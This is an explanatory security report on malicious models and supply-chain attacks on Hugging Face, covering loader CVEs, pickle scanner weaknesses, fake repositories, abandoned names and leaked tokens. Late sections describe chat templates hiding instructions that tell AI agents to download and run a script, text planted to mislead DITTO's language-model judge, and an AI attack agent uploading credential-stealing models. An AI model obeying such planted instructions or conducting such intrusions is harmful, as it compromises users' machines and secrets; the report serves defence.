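The most serious such flaw in transformers was CVE-2026-4372. Pluto Security, which discovered it, traces it to three design decisions in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*. Transformers copied every field in a model's `config.json` into its own settings, including fields meant for internal use. One internal field selected the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. A newer feature let that field name a repository on the Hub, from which transformers would download and import a Python package. It did this without checking `trust_remote_code`, so a single line in a settings file could run a stranger's code without a prompt or warning.

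Sources disagree about which versions were vulnerable. Pluto Security says 4.56.0 to 5.2.x were, and only if the user had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. The CVE Program's official record, *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because it identifies the release that introduced the vulnerable route, but upgrading to 5.3.0 is the right response either way. That version ignores the dangerous field and another like it, and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for such packages unless they come from Hugging Face's official collection.

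Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions while the flaw was live, a figure that SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated. This considerably overstates the exposure, because the attack required the `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Automated systems also often download one package many times, and the attack worked only if users loaded a malicious model. An assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA in the CVE record listed no known exploitation as of 26 May 2026.

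Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, about ten days after Pluto Security's report, but the CVE did not appear until 24 May. For those 81 days, the only public notice was a mention among routine changes in the release notes, which left out that the flaw allowed code execution. Almost three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads.

Zaban and Shani's report of 27 July 2026 made the diffusers flaws widely known, although Hugging Face had fixed them about three months earlier. In each case, diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, and the two steps could give different results.

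- CVE-2026-44827 came from a missing value. When the user did not name a custom pipeline (the code that connects a model's parts), the check correctly concluded that the user had not asked for one. The loading step turned the missing value into the word "None" and looked for a Python file of that name in the repository. If an attacker had put one there, it ran.
- CVE-2026-45804 was a race. Diffusers fetched the configuration, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could add code that the check had not seen. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, and the attack worked only if the user didn't already have the files. But the owner of a popular repository could make brief changes again and again until some downloads fell into the gap.
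- CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases. In one, the user took a model from one repository and its pipeline from another, and diffusers checked the wrong one. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a folder on their own computer. Diffusers then skipped the download function, which was where the check was.

The flaws affect all versions before 0.38.0. According to the maintainers' advisory for CVE-2026-44513, OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026), the check is now in the function that all custom code must pass through, whatever its source. This is sounder than adding a check for each known route, because it should also cover undiscovered routes.

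Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in transformers, which affects users who have knowingly allowed remote code. In some cases, the library checks one version of the repository but may then download newer code if the owner has just changed it. It prints a warning but still runs the new code, so a user who approved one version may end up running another that they have never read. Users can avoid this by specifying the exact version they want.

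CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described a flaw with milder consequences in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). The flaw, CVE-2026-80047, affects transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. A repository can include a Python file with its own code for generating text. Transformers copied that file to the user's disk before asking for consent, and the file stayed there even if the user refused. Refusing did prevent the code from running, but where several loads share the same storage folder, a later load of a trusted model might pick up the leftover file. Hugging Face had released no fix when CERT/CC published the notice on 1 September 2026. CERT/CC advised users to avoid the affected function with untrusted repositories and to clear the folder from time to time.

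### PickleBall

PyTorch blocks libraries like flair because it uses the same list of permitted functions for every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate list for each library, on the premise that a library's source code shows what its models legitimately need.

PickleBall first analyses this source code without running it. Starting from the class that represents a model, it recursively works out which types of object the model can contain. It also collects the functions needed to restore each type from a file. For example, if a library rebuilds its tensors with a function that reads weights from disk, PickleBall finds that function in the tensor class and permits it. It would not permit a function that runs system commands unless the library's own models needed one. When the user opens a file, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle module and blocks anything outside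 the resulting policy.

In tests on 252 harmless models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). It added about 2.6% to the running time. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models.

That 79.8% can't be compared with PyTorch's result in the survey of repositories, where its loader blocked only 15.4%, because PyTorch's loader did much worse on PickleBall's test set. Even so, a tool that rejects a fifth of legitimate models would frustrate many users, and some would go back to loading files without protection.

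PickleBall's developers also acknowledge that, although it stops a file from calling arbitrary functions, an attacker may still be able to build an attack from functions that the policy permits. Digregorio and colleagues bypassed Keras's list of trusted modules in a similar way, using Keras's own code. PickleBall blocked all 84 existing malicious models in its evaluation, but that is weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who has studied the policy. A library whose models use many powerful functions would also get a permissive policy, even if the analysis were accurate.

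### Who is responsible

Some maintainers hold that people should not load untrusted models at all. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user who could not upgrade had tried to fix CVE-2025-32434 by copying ten changes from version 2.6 into the older version. The reply was that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general". Google's open-source security team took a similar position when Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored `safe_mode` for HDF5 files. The team marked the problem as infeasible to fix, said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and conceded that the setting might have "a poor name".

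There is a good technical argument for this view. A loader that can rebuild a wide range of Python objects needs a wide range of functions, and nobody can be sure that a list of permitted functions leaves no route to an attack. As the Google team put it, "models are code". However, the team told the researchers that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who later fixed the problem that the team had said was infeasible to fix.

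Digregorio and colleagues object that the maintainers' own words encourage people to rely on these settings. They surveyed machine-learning practitioners without telling them that the study was about security, and analysed answers from the 53 of 62 participants who had experience loading or sharing models. Nine of the 53 named cybersecurity as their main field. Participants read short loading scripts and rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running them on a shared model.

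| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 (25%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the one for Keras was much larger. With safe mode on, only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity worried about code execution. Separately, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with built-in scanners.

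Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings do block the simplest attacks. The survey was also small and recruited through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general. It did not test the same setting under different names, which would have been the most direct way to measure a name's effect. The most telling comparison is between the two unprotected scripts, which can both run arbitrary code. 44 people worried about the one with `safe_mode=False`, but only 28 worried about the one with `weights_only=False`. The word "safe" probably alerted people to the danger when the setting was off, and by the same logic it would reassure them too much when the setting was on.

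The researchers want developers to describe these settings as protection against known attacks, and to require users to enable risky older formats explicitly. Skops now requires this for pickle. Even with clearer names, many people would still be using old versions. In the three weeks after Keras 3.9.0 came out with its security fix, the next most downloaded versions were two from 2023, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

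Individuals can follow the maintainers' advice by downloading models only from organisations they trust, but a hosting platform that converts or previews uploads has to open files from strangers. Pluto Security recommends that operators of such platforms assume any loader can run code, whatever its settings, and load models in isolated processes with no production credentials and limited internet access.

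## Scanning uploads for malicious code

A hosting platform cannot choose who uploads files, so it relies on scanners to check them before any loader opens them. The platform can use the results to stop its own workers from processing a dangerous file and to warn people about to download it.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face runs a ClamAV antivirus scan each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has added detection of unsafe pickle content in `.pt` and `.pkl` files, so the warning in Hugging Face's older *Pickle Scanning* page that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks is out of date.

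Besides scanning with ClamAV and listing suspicious pickle imports, Hugging Face uses TruffleHog to look for passwords and access keys. According to Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*, the platform emails the user if TruffleHog confirms that a credential works. The email does not disable the credential or remove it from the file. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of the platform's public datasets.

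Outside companies supply three more sets of results:

- Protect AI's Guardian looks for attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. It had scanned 4.47 million versions of models by 1 April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*.
- JFrog's scanner tries to establish whether the code in a model is harmful, because much of it is not. JFrog (2025) claimed that this removes 96% of the false alarms that other scanners raise on Hugging Face.
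- VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, has supplied results for Hugging Face's file pages since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

These tools can give different results. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* notes that JFrog may call a model malicious when Hugging Face does not call it dangerous, or vice versa. Some files have no result because they are still waiting to be scanned or the scan failed. When a scan finds something, Hugging Face puts a warning on the repository and advises the owner to remove the file.

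### How a static scanner decides

A static scanner examines a file without running it. For a pickle-based model, it works in four steps:

1. It unpacks the model file and finds the pickle program inside.
2. It reads the opcodes in order without executing them.
3. It records the name of every function or class that the program would import.
4. It compares those names with a list of allowed names (an allowlist), a list of forbidden names (a denylist), or both.

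Whether a scanner flags a file depends largely on whether it uses a denylist or an allowlist. A denylist scanner, such as Protect AI's open-source ModelScan, passes a file unless it finds a forbidden name. It would probably pass the harmless pickle file from earlier, which imports Python's factorial function, because factorial is unlikely to be on the denylist. An allowlist scanner flags every name that is not on its list. PyTorch's allowlist for `weights_only` does not include factorial, so a scanner using that list would flag the same file.

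PickleScan, the open-source tool on which Hugging Face's pickle scan is based, uses both lists and leaves users to judge any name on neither. Liu and colleagues criticise this approach because many dangerous functions have innocent-looking names, and because users stop reading warnings after seeing many false alarms. Hugging Face describes its lists as a best effort and the scan as "not 100% foolproof".

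### The theoretical limit

No scanner can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do something harmful. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. If a perfect scanner existed, someone could add a harmful command to the end of any harmless program and use the scanner to find out whether the original program stops, because the command would run only if it did.

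Pickle's own virtual machine has no loops, so the opcodes in a file always come to an end. The limit still applies because a pickle file can call functions that run any Python program. (Strictly, Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for a scanner to check.)

The proof does not rule out a scanner whose only errors are rejecting harmless files. A scanner that refused every file, for example, would never miss an attack. A more useful scanner would use an allowlist and accept a file only if every function the file uses is known to be harmless. This is safe under three conditions: the listed functions must be harmless in any combination and with any arguments, the scanner must examine everything the loader will run, and each name must refer to the same code on the user's machine as it did when someone approved it.

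Allowlists reject some harmless files, and how many depends on the list. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested 3,000 popular text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. PyTorch's `weights_only` list rejected 54 of them (1.8%). Fickling, an allowlist scanner from the security firm Trail of Bits, flagged 2,834 (94.5%), mostly because its list left out common PyTorch functions. Fickling also has a separate mode that enforces a list of safe machine-learning imports as a file loads (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025), but the test appears to have used its general analysis instead.

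A platform can use a strict allowlist for files that its own workers open automatically, and either refuse the rest or open them only in isolation. A public catalogue can refuse fewer files if it is to keep hosting unusual models. It can label files, but a clean result from a denylist scanner means only that the scanner found no forbidden name.

### Incomplete lists

Denylists miss attacks mainly because harmful functions are easy to wrap in other functions. A list may forbid Python's function for running system commands but omit a little-known helper that calls it, such as one in a testing or documentation tool. A file can then run system commands by naming the helper instead.

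Liu and colleagues searched for such helpers in Python's built-in libraries and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, three packages common on machine-learning computers. Their program first looked for functions that pass their inputs to a dangerous operation and found 447 candidates. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote and tested an attack for each. The attacks worked for 104 functions, and the researchers added 29 by hand, for a total of 133. About half could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files.

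The researchers put each function in an ordinary pickle file, so that every scanner could read it, and tested four scanners. Protect AI's online service did best but missed 89% of the functions. PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's own pickle scan missed nearly all of them. These figures apply to attacks that deliberately exploit gaps in the lists, not to the average malicious upload. But much of the search was automatic, so finding gaps no longer takes much expertise.

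A longer denylist would catch these 133 functions but miss similar ones in the next release of a library or in packages nobody has searched. Tools like the researchers' could help defenders find such functions before attackers do.

### When scanner and loader read a file differently

A scanner can also miss an attack that uses a forbidden function if it never reads the relevant part of the file. Scanners usually have their own code for unpacking and reading models, which may handle some files differently than the loader does.

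The best-known example is nullifAI, a technique that the security firm ReversingLabs found in two Hugging Face models in February 2025. Each model's pickle program began with malicious instructions and broke off soon afterwards with an error. Python executes opcodes in order, so it ran the malicious instructions before reaching the error. Hugging Face's scanner could not process the damaged file properly and did not flag it as unsafe. The models were also packed in a different archive format from the one PyTorch normally uses.

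The hidden code let a remote computer control the victim's machine. ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a test of the technique than part of an active campaign. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report, and PickleScan's developers changed the tool to detect dangerous instructions in broken files.

That change fixed one of many differences. Liu and colleagues hid an easily recognisable attack in files for each of the 22 loading routes they had found. All four scanners missed it completely on 19 routes, often because they did not unpack an archive or compression format that the loader accepts. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that still loads normally. Seven of these worked against all four scanners.

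A platform can reduce the danger by treating a failed scan as a warning rather than as a clean result, but this can also lead it to block harmless files. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files in popular repositories that lacked a valid scan result from Hugging Face. They inspected all the files and found nothing malicious. A platform that blocked every unreadable file would have blocked all of these.

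### Which scanners researchers tested, and what changed

Three studies between August 2025 and October 2026 tested overlapping sets of tools, but not always the same versions.

| Tool | Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | Pradhan and colleagues, July 2026 | Qin and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0.0.26 | 0.0.32 | Latest at the time |
| ModelScan | 0.8.5 | 0.8.7 | Latest at the time |
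| Fickling | Not tested | 0.1.5 | Latest at the time |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | Not tested | PyTorch 2.9.1 | Not tested |
| ModelTracer (runs the file and watches its behaviour) | Not tested | 0.0.1 | Not tested |
| Hugging Face's pickle scan | Full test | A few uploads | Existing labels only |
| Protect AI's online scanner | Full test | A few uploads | Not tested |
| JFrog, ClamAV and VirusTotal on Hugging Face | Not tested | A few uploads | Not tested |

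Developers have closed some of the gaps from the first study. Protect AI updated its online scanner after the researchers reported several of them, including nested archives, compressed files and some of the 133 functions. Keras 3.9.0 closed one loading route. Nvidia closed one of two routes in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing the other for a year, because a fix would have made the software unusable. The TorchServe team, whose program serves PyTorch models, considered its route an intended feature.

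The open-source scanners improved less. Pradhan and colleagues ran newer versions of them on 57 files that used functions from the 2025 study. PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. Qin and colleagues recreated seven of the loading routes, and the latest versions of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not read any of the files.

### ShadowPickle

Pradhan and colleagues designed three attacks that rely on code outside the model file. In the first, the model calls a function from a public Python package that the victim has installed. In the second, it calls a function in a Python file that comes with the model. In the third, the victim has installed a tampered package that replaces one of Python's standard modules. The model then uses a name that allowlists permit, but the code behind the name has changed.

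The researchers inserted each attack into 1,000 popular models and also tested 3,000 clean ones.

| Tool | Public package, caught of 1,000 | Accompanying file, caught of 1,000 | Tampered module, caught of 1,000 | Clean models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| `weights_only` | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
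| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

The paper's headline figure, a 63% evasion rate for the tampered-module attack, is an average over five very different tools. Two caught no cases, and Fickling caught all of them, but Fickling also flagged almost every clean model, so its perfect score means little. `weights_only` caught 39 tampered-module files only because of how those models happened to end, and a small change to the attack prevented even those detections.

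ModelTracer did much better than the denylist scanners without flagging any clean models. It loads the model and records the system calls made during loading, so detection doesn't depend on the name of the function. However, it missed attacks that only read a file and printed its contents, because it treats those operations as normal. It also has to run hostile code, which a platform can only do safely on an isolated machine.

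The researchers uploaded only a few examples to Hugging Face itself, so those results are much weaker evidence. The platform's pickle scan marked the first two attacks as suspicious because they imported unfamiliar names, but it missed the tampered-module attack. JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal missed the basic version of all three attacks.

The tampered-module attack is less alarming than its detection rates suggest, because the victim must first install the attacker's package. An attacker who can persuade someone to do that can usually run code without the model. A platform worker that only converts models would not normally install the package, although a build machine might. The first two attacks require the victim to turn `weights_only` off. The publishers of some legitimate models ask users to do the same, so the request would not necessarily look suspicious.

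The researchers also modified `weights_only` to check that Python's standard modules come from their normal location. This version caught all 3,000 malicious models and still flagged only 54 clean ones. The check addresses the third condition for a safe allowlist, that a name must still refer to the approved code.

### DITTO

Qin and colleagues argue that scanners should consider both a function's name and how a file uses it. Their example is `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object. Attackers use it to reach dangerous functions, but YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, uses it to restore ordinary parts of a network.

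DITTO uses the normal loading library to find the pickle program, so it scans the same data that the loader reads. It then imitates pickle's virtual machine but replaces each sensitive operation with a placeholder instead of executing it, and records what the file would import, call and change. DITTO removes routine steps from this record, which shortens it by about 89% on average. Finally, a language model checks whether the remaining steps look like the normal rebuilding of a model.

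The researchers tested it on 959 clean and 92 malicious files, a collection they call PickleBench. *ShadowPickle* uses a different test set with the same name.

| Scanner | Files it could read, of 1,051 | Clean files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
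| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The percentages exclude files that a scanner could not read, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and could not read another nine, so it failed to detect 16 of the 92 (17%). PickleScan's score of 0% excludes at least the seven files with unusual loading routes.

PickleScan flagged 28.7% of clean files here but none in *ShadowPickle*. One reason is that the clean models in *ShadowPickle* had already passed Hugging Face's scanners, whereas this collection deliberately included files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. It also seems that only Qin and colleagues counted unfamiliar imports as alarms.

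DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model that makes the final judgement. The table shows results with the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The default model raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them its conclusion contradicted its reasoning.

An attacker could also include text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. They did not test DITTO against *ShadowPickle*'s tampered modules, which it would probably miss because it treats functions on PyTorch's allowlist as safe and removes them from the record.

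### False alarms at the scale of a hub

Malicious models seem to be so rare that even an accurate scanner would raise mostly false alarms. Düzgün's census found five malicious repositories among the 226,310 that contained GGUF files. Suppose that a scanner detects all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones:

- False alarms: 0.1% of 226,305 is about 226.
- Total alerts: 226 + 5 = 231.
- Share of alerts that are real: 5 ÷ 231, or about 2%.

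Half the alerts would be real only if the scanner wrongly flagged no more than about one clean repository in 45,000. The census count is a minimum, but even if there were ten times as many malicious repositories, only about 18% of alerts would be real.

Benchmark results don't show this problem because a far larger share of files are malicious in a benchmark than on a hub. In DITTO's test, nearly 9% of the files were malicious, and about 93% of its alerts were correct. At the same error rates, DITTO would raise about 1,584 false alarms on the 226,310 repositories, and only 0.3% of its alerts would be correct.

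Hugging Face's own labels show a similar pattern. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories that had valid scan results. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO that used `getattr`.

False alarms do less harm if staff check them before users see them. At ten minutes each, one person could review 226 alerts in about a week. A second, slower scanner, such as DITTO, could also recheck the alerts. If DITTO's mistakes were unrelated to the first scanner's, only one or two of the 226 false alarms would remain. But files that trigger a false alarm in one scanner are more likely to trigger one in another, so more would remain.

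### The case for scanning anyway

Scanning uploads takes little compute. People add roughly 3,500 models to Hugging Face every day. At PickleScan's speed in the DITTO test, a laptop could check one file from each of them in about 12 minutes. DITTO would need about four hours, which is still manageable for a large platform.

Simple scanners also catch most attackers who don't try to hide. Pradhan and colleagues tested 85 malicious files that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of them, but neither had caught any of the 3,000 *ShadowPickle* files. The result on the 85 files probably overstates the scanners' performance, because the earlier researchers found those files with their own scanner, and files that evade scanners are less likely to end up in such a collection. Still, a platform that stopped scanning would let in attacks that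 it can currently block at almost no cost.

Scanners can also help after researchers discover a malicious file by other means, because a platform can add the file's signature and search for copies under other names. JFrog scans public models every few hours and continually updates its database of known malicious ones, so it can flag a model that passed at upload. This protects later users but not people who have already loaded the model.

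## Impersonation, stolen tokens and proof of origin

Scanners examine a file's contents, but they cannot establish whether the file comes from the person or company named on its page. Many people rely on that name when choosing a model.

Identity here means who controls an account. Integrity means a file has not changed since publication. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a model and how. Any one of them can hold while the other two fail. Suppose a fictional laboratory, Aster, publishes a translation model from its own account, with a signed record of how it trained the model.

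- Identity alone: Aster still controls its account, but a customer downloads the model from another company's server, where an intruder has altered the weights and deleted the training record.
- Integrity alone: a thief takes over Aster's account and uploads a different model. Users receive exactly the file that the thief uploaded, but Aster did not make it and no longer controls the account.
- Provenance alone: the thief keeps Aster's model and its training record but changes some of the weights. The record is genuine and still true of the original model, but it no longer describes the file that users download.

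### Fake models in 2026

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `Aster/translator`. Account names are unique, but anyone can publish another `translator` under a different account and copy the original's description.

An attacker impersonated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a genuine public release, on Hugging Face. The security firm HiddenLayer found the fake repository on 7 May 2026 and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, and added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. The script began with decoy code that imitated model training. A function whose name suggested a file check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden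 window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository.

On Windows, the command led to a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux computers, it failed silently. The attack didn't require a loader flaw or an unsafe setting, because users ran the script themselves.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. This is good evidence that the likes were fake but only indirect evidence about the downloads. Only Windows users who ran the script could have been victims, and nobody has published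 a count of them. There may still have been many, because the inflated numbers probably helped the repository top a list that real people read.

Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The firm also found six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its commands from the same address.

A campaign that began in September 2026 targeted servers instead of personal computers. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The attacker hoped to reach people running models on GPU servers with the programs Xinference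 and GPUStack. If a user allowed remote code, a Python script ran before the model loaded and installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the server's processors to earn money for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access, and a later one could escape from a container to the host.

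The most popular fake had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model. Pluto Security warns that the download count is not a count of infected servers, but there is separate evidence of real victims. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and the researchers saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment. The machines stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

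Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

The AI agent whose credential-stealing models JFrog reported on 24 November also came back under a new name. According to ThreatRoundup, the first of those models could run its code through Python files in the repository, two pickle files or a chat template designed to escape its restricted engine. Default settings in current versions of PyTorch and transformers block the pickle and template routes, and the Python files run only if the user allows remote code.

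Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it. JFrog concluded that the agent was testing it. The program collected that machine's secrets and published them on Hugging Face. They included an API key and a database password, and showed that the agent was ARTEX, a tool for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

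The program sent stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using an access token stored in the program's code. Many companies cannot stop this traffic by blocking Hugging Face, because their servers download models from it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting these servers read from the site but blocking requests that write to it.

A simple size check would have caught some of these fakes. The most popular fake Qwen2 repository and the agent's second model had no weights. Neither did an earlier fake Qwen2 model, which halaali198 (2026) reported on 30 March in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*. It consisted of a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, although some had not finished. A platform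 could warn users when a supposed language model is a thousand times too small to be one. Attackers could get around this by including a copy of real weights, but each replacement would then take longer to upload.

### What one census can show

In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories during a census for the security project Malspark. Two accounts had published them, and both offered "uncensored" models.

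The account `Mir2k` uploaded two models with a Windows remote-control program hidden after the weights. On 26 November it changed their chat templates so that each model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. According to Düzgün, nobody had publicly reported this combination before.

The account `timdedid` targeted AI agents with hidden template instructions like those Fogel and colleagues had tested. The instructions told the agent to download and run a script. The phrase "What is" triggered them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), so an ordinary question could start the attack.

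The evidence does not support the figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report. The two `Mir2k` models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Copies from before 26 November contain the hidden program but not the command that starts it. Düzgün counted downloads on 27 November, so most of the 1,946 were probably harmless unless the user later fetched the new version. Even then, the user had to be on Windows and run the command. The other 482 downloads endangered only people who connected the model to an agent that could run commands.

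A census can find things that are too rare for a sample to catch reliably. A random sample of 10,000 of the 3.27 million repositories would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of the five. The findings are also easy to check. KIberblick did not need to download a model on Ollama to confirm that it was a copy of one of the five. It compared the model's SHA-256 value, a digital fingerprint, with the one Düzgün had published.

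The scanner looked only for particular tricks in GGUF files, so it would not detect a hostile Python script like those in the fake Qwen2 models. The census also missed anything Hugging Face had already removed, anything uploaded later, and everything outside the model repositories, such as Spaces. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that promoted fake computer game cheats. At least one of the installers they advertised, along with 1,559 GitHub repositories, contained a password-stealing program.

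A single scanner's results don't show how many malicious repositories it missed, even among those using tricks it was designed to find. Adding a second, independent scanner would allow an estimate, using the method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the second scanner found four malicious repositories, including two of Düzgün's five. It would have caught two-fifths of Düzgün's group. If it caught the same share of all malicious repositories, the total would be 4 ÷ (2/5) = 10. Real scanners tend to look for the same things, so their findings would overlap more than those of independent scanners, and the estimate would be too low. Düzgün's scanner is open source, so other researchers can at least repeat the census and see how the count changes.

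### Abandoned account names

An attacker can sometimes take over the exact name of a trusted model. In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, described how this works on Hugging Face. When a user deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a model with the same name as one the old owner published. Any program that fetches the model by name will get the new file.

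If the owner deleted the account without moving the model, programs that use the model stop working, and someone will probably investigate before an attacker uploads a replacement under the same name. The danger is harder to notice when the owner first transferred the model to another account, for example after a company merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and developers have no reason to update their code. If the owner then deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model there. The redirect ends, and programs that relied on it start to receive the attacker's model instead of the genuine one.

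Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models in a few steps. In Google's Vertex AI, the researchers found models that Google still marked as verified although their authors no longer had Hugging Face accounts. They registered one of the authors' names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their server. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint, the service that answers requests to the model. Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, also listed models whose names an attacker could claim.

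Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models with missing authors and prevents customers from deploying them. This blocks the method the researchers used, but the check could miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but when it published its findings, it warned that the problem remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

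Hugging Face could prevent this by never releasing a deleted name. This would be a small inconvenience, mainly to people who want a name that someone else once used. A catalogue like Vertex AI could instead record which account it originally verified, using a permanent account number if the hub supplies one. Hugging Face evidently has such numbers, because JFrog's agent kept the same one when it changed its name.

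### How a leaked token becomes a malicious update

Anyone can read a public model, but anyone with a write-access token for it can also change it. Developers leak tokens mostly by accident, for instance by pasting one into a notebook to make a download work and then publishing the notebook. Someone who finds the token can ask the hub which account it belongs to and what it allows. If it allows writing, they can upload a new version of a trusted model. The page, the account and the download count stay the same, and everyone who fetches the latest version gets the altered file.

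A token that permits only reading is less dangerous, but it can still expose private models and datasets.

In November 2023, the security firm Lasso searched Hugging Face and GitHub and found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens, according to SecurityWeek. The tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' accounts. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes the 655 write tokens to organisations, but SecurityWeek's version is more plausible because it gives a separate figure for organisations. Some of the tokens could be used to change repositories for Meta's Llama, a widely used family of open models.

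After an intrusion into Spaces in 2024, Hugging Face abolished tokens shared by a whole organisation, which had made it hard to trace who did what. It also expanded its search for leaked tokens so that it could cancel them, as SecurityWeek reported. The company planned to replace its general read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which a user can limit to particular repositories and actions. An attacker who stole a fine-grained token might still be able to replace one model, but not everything the token's owner can change.

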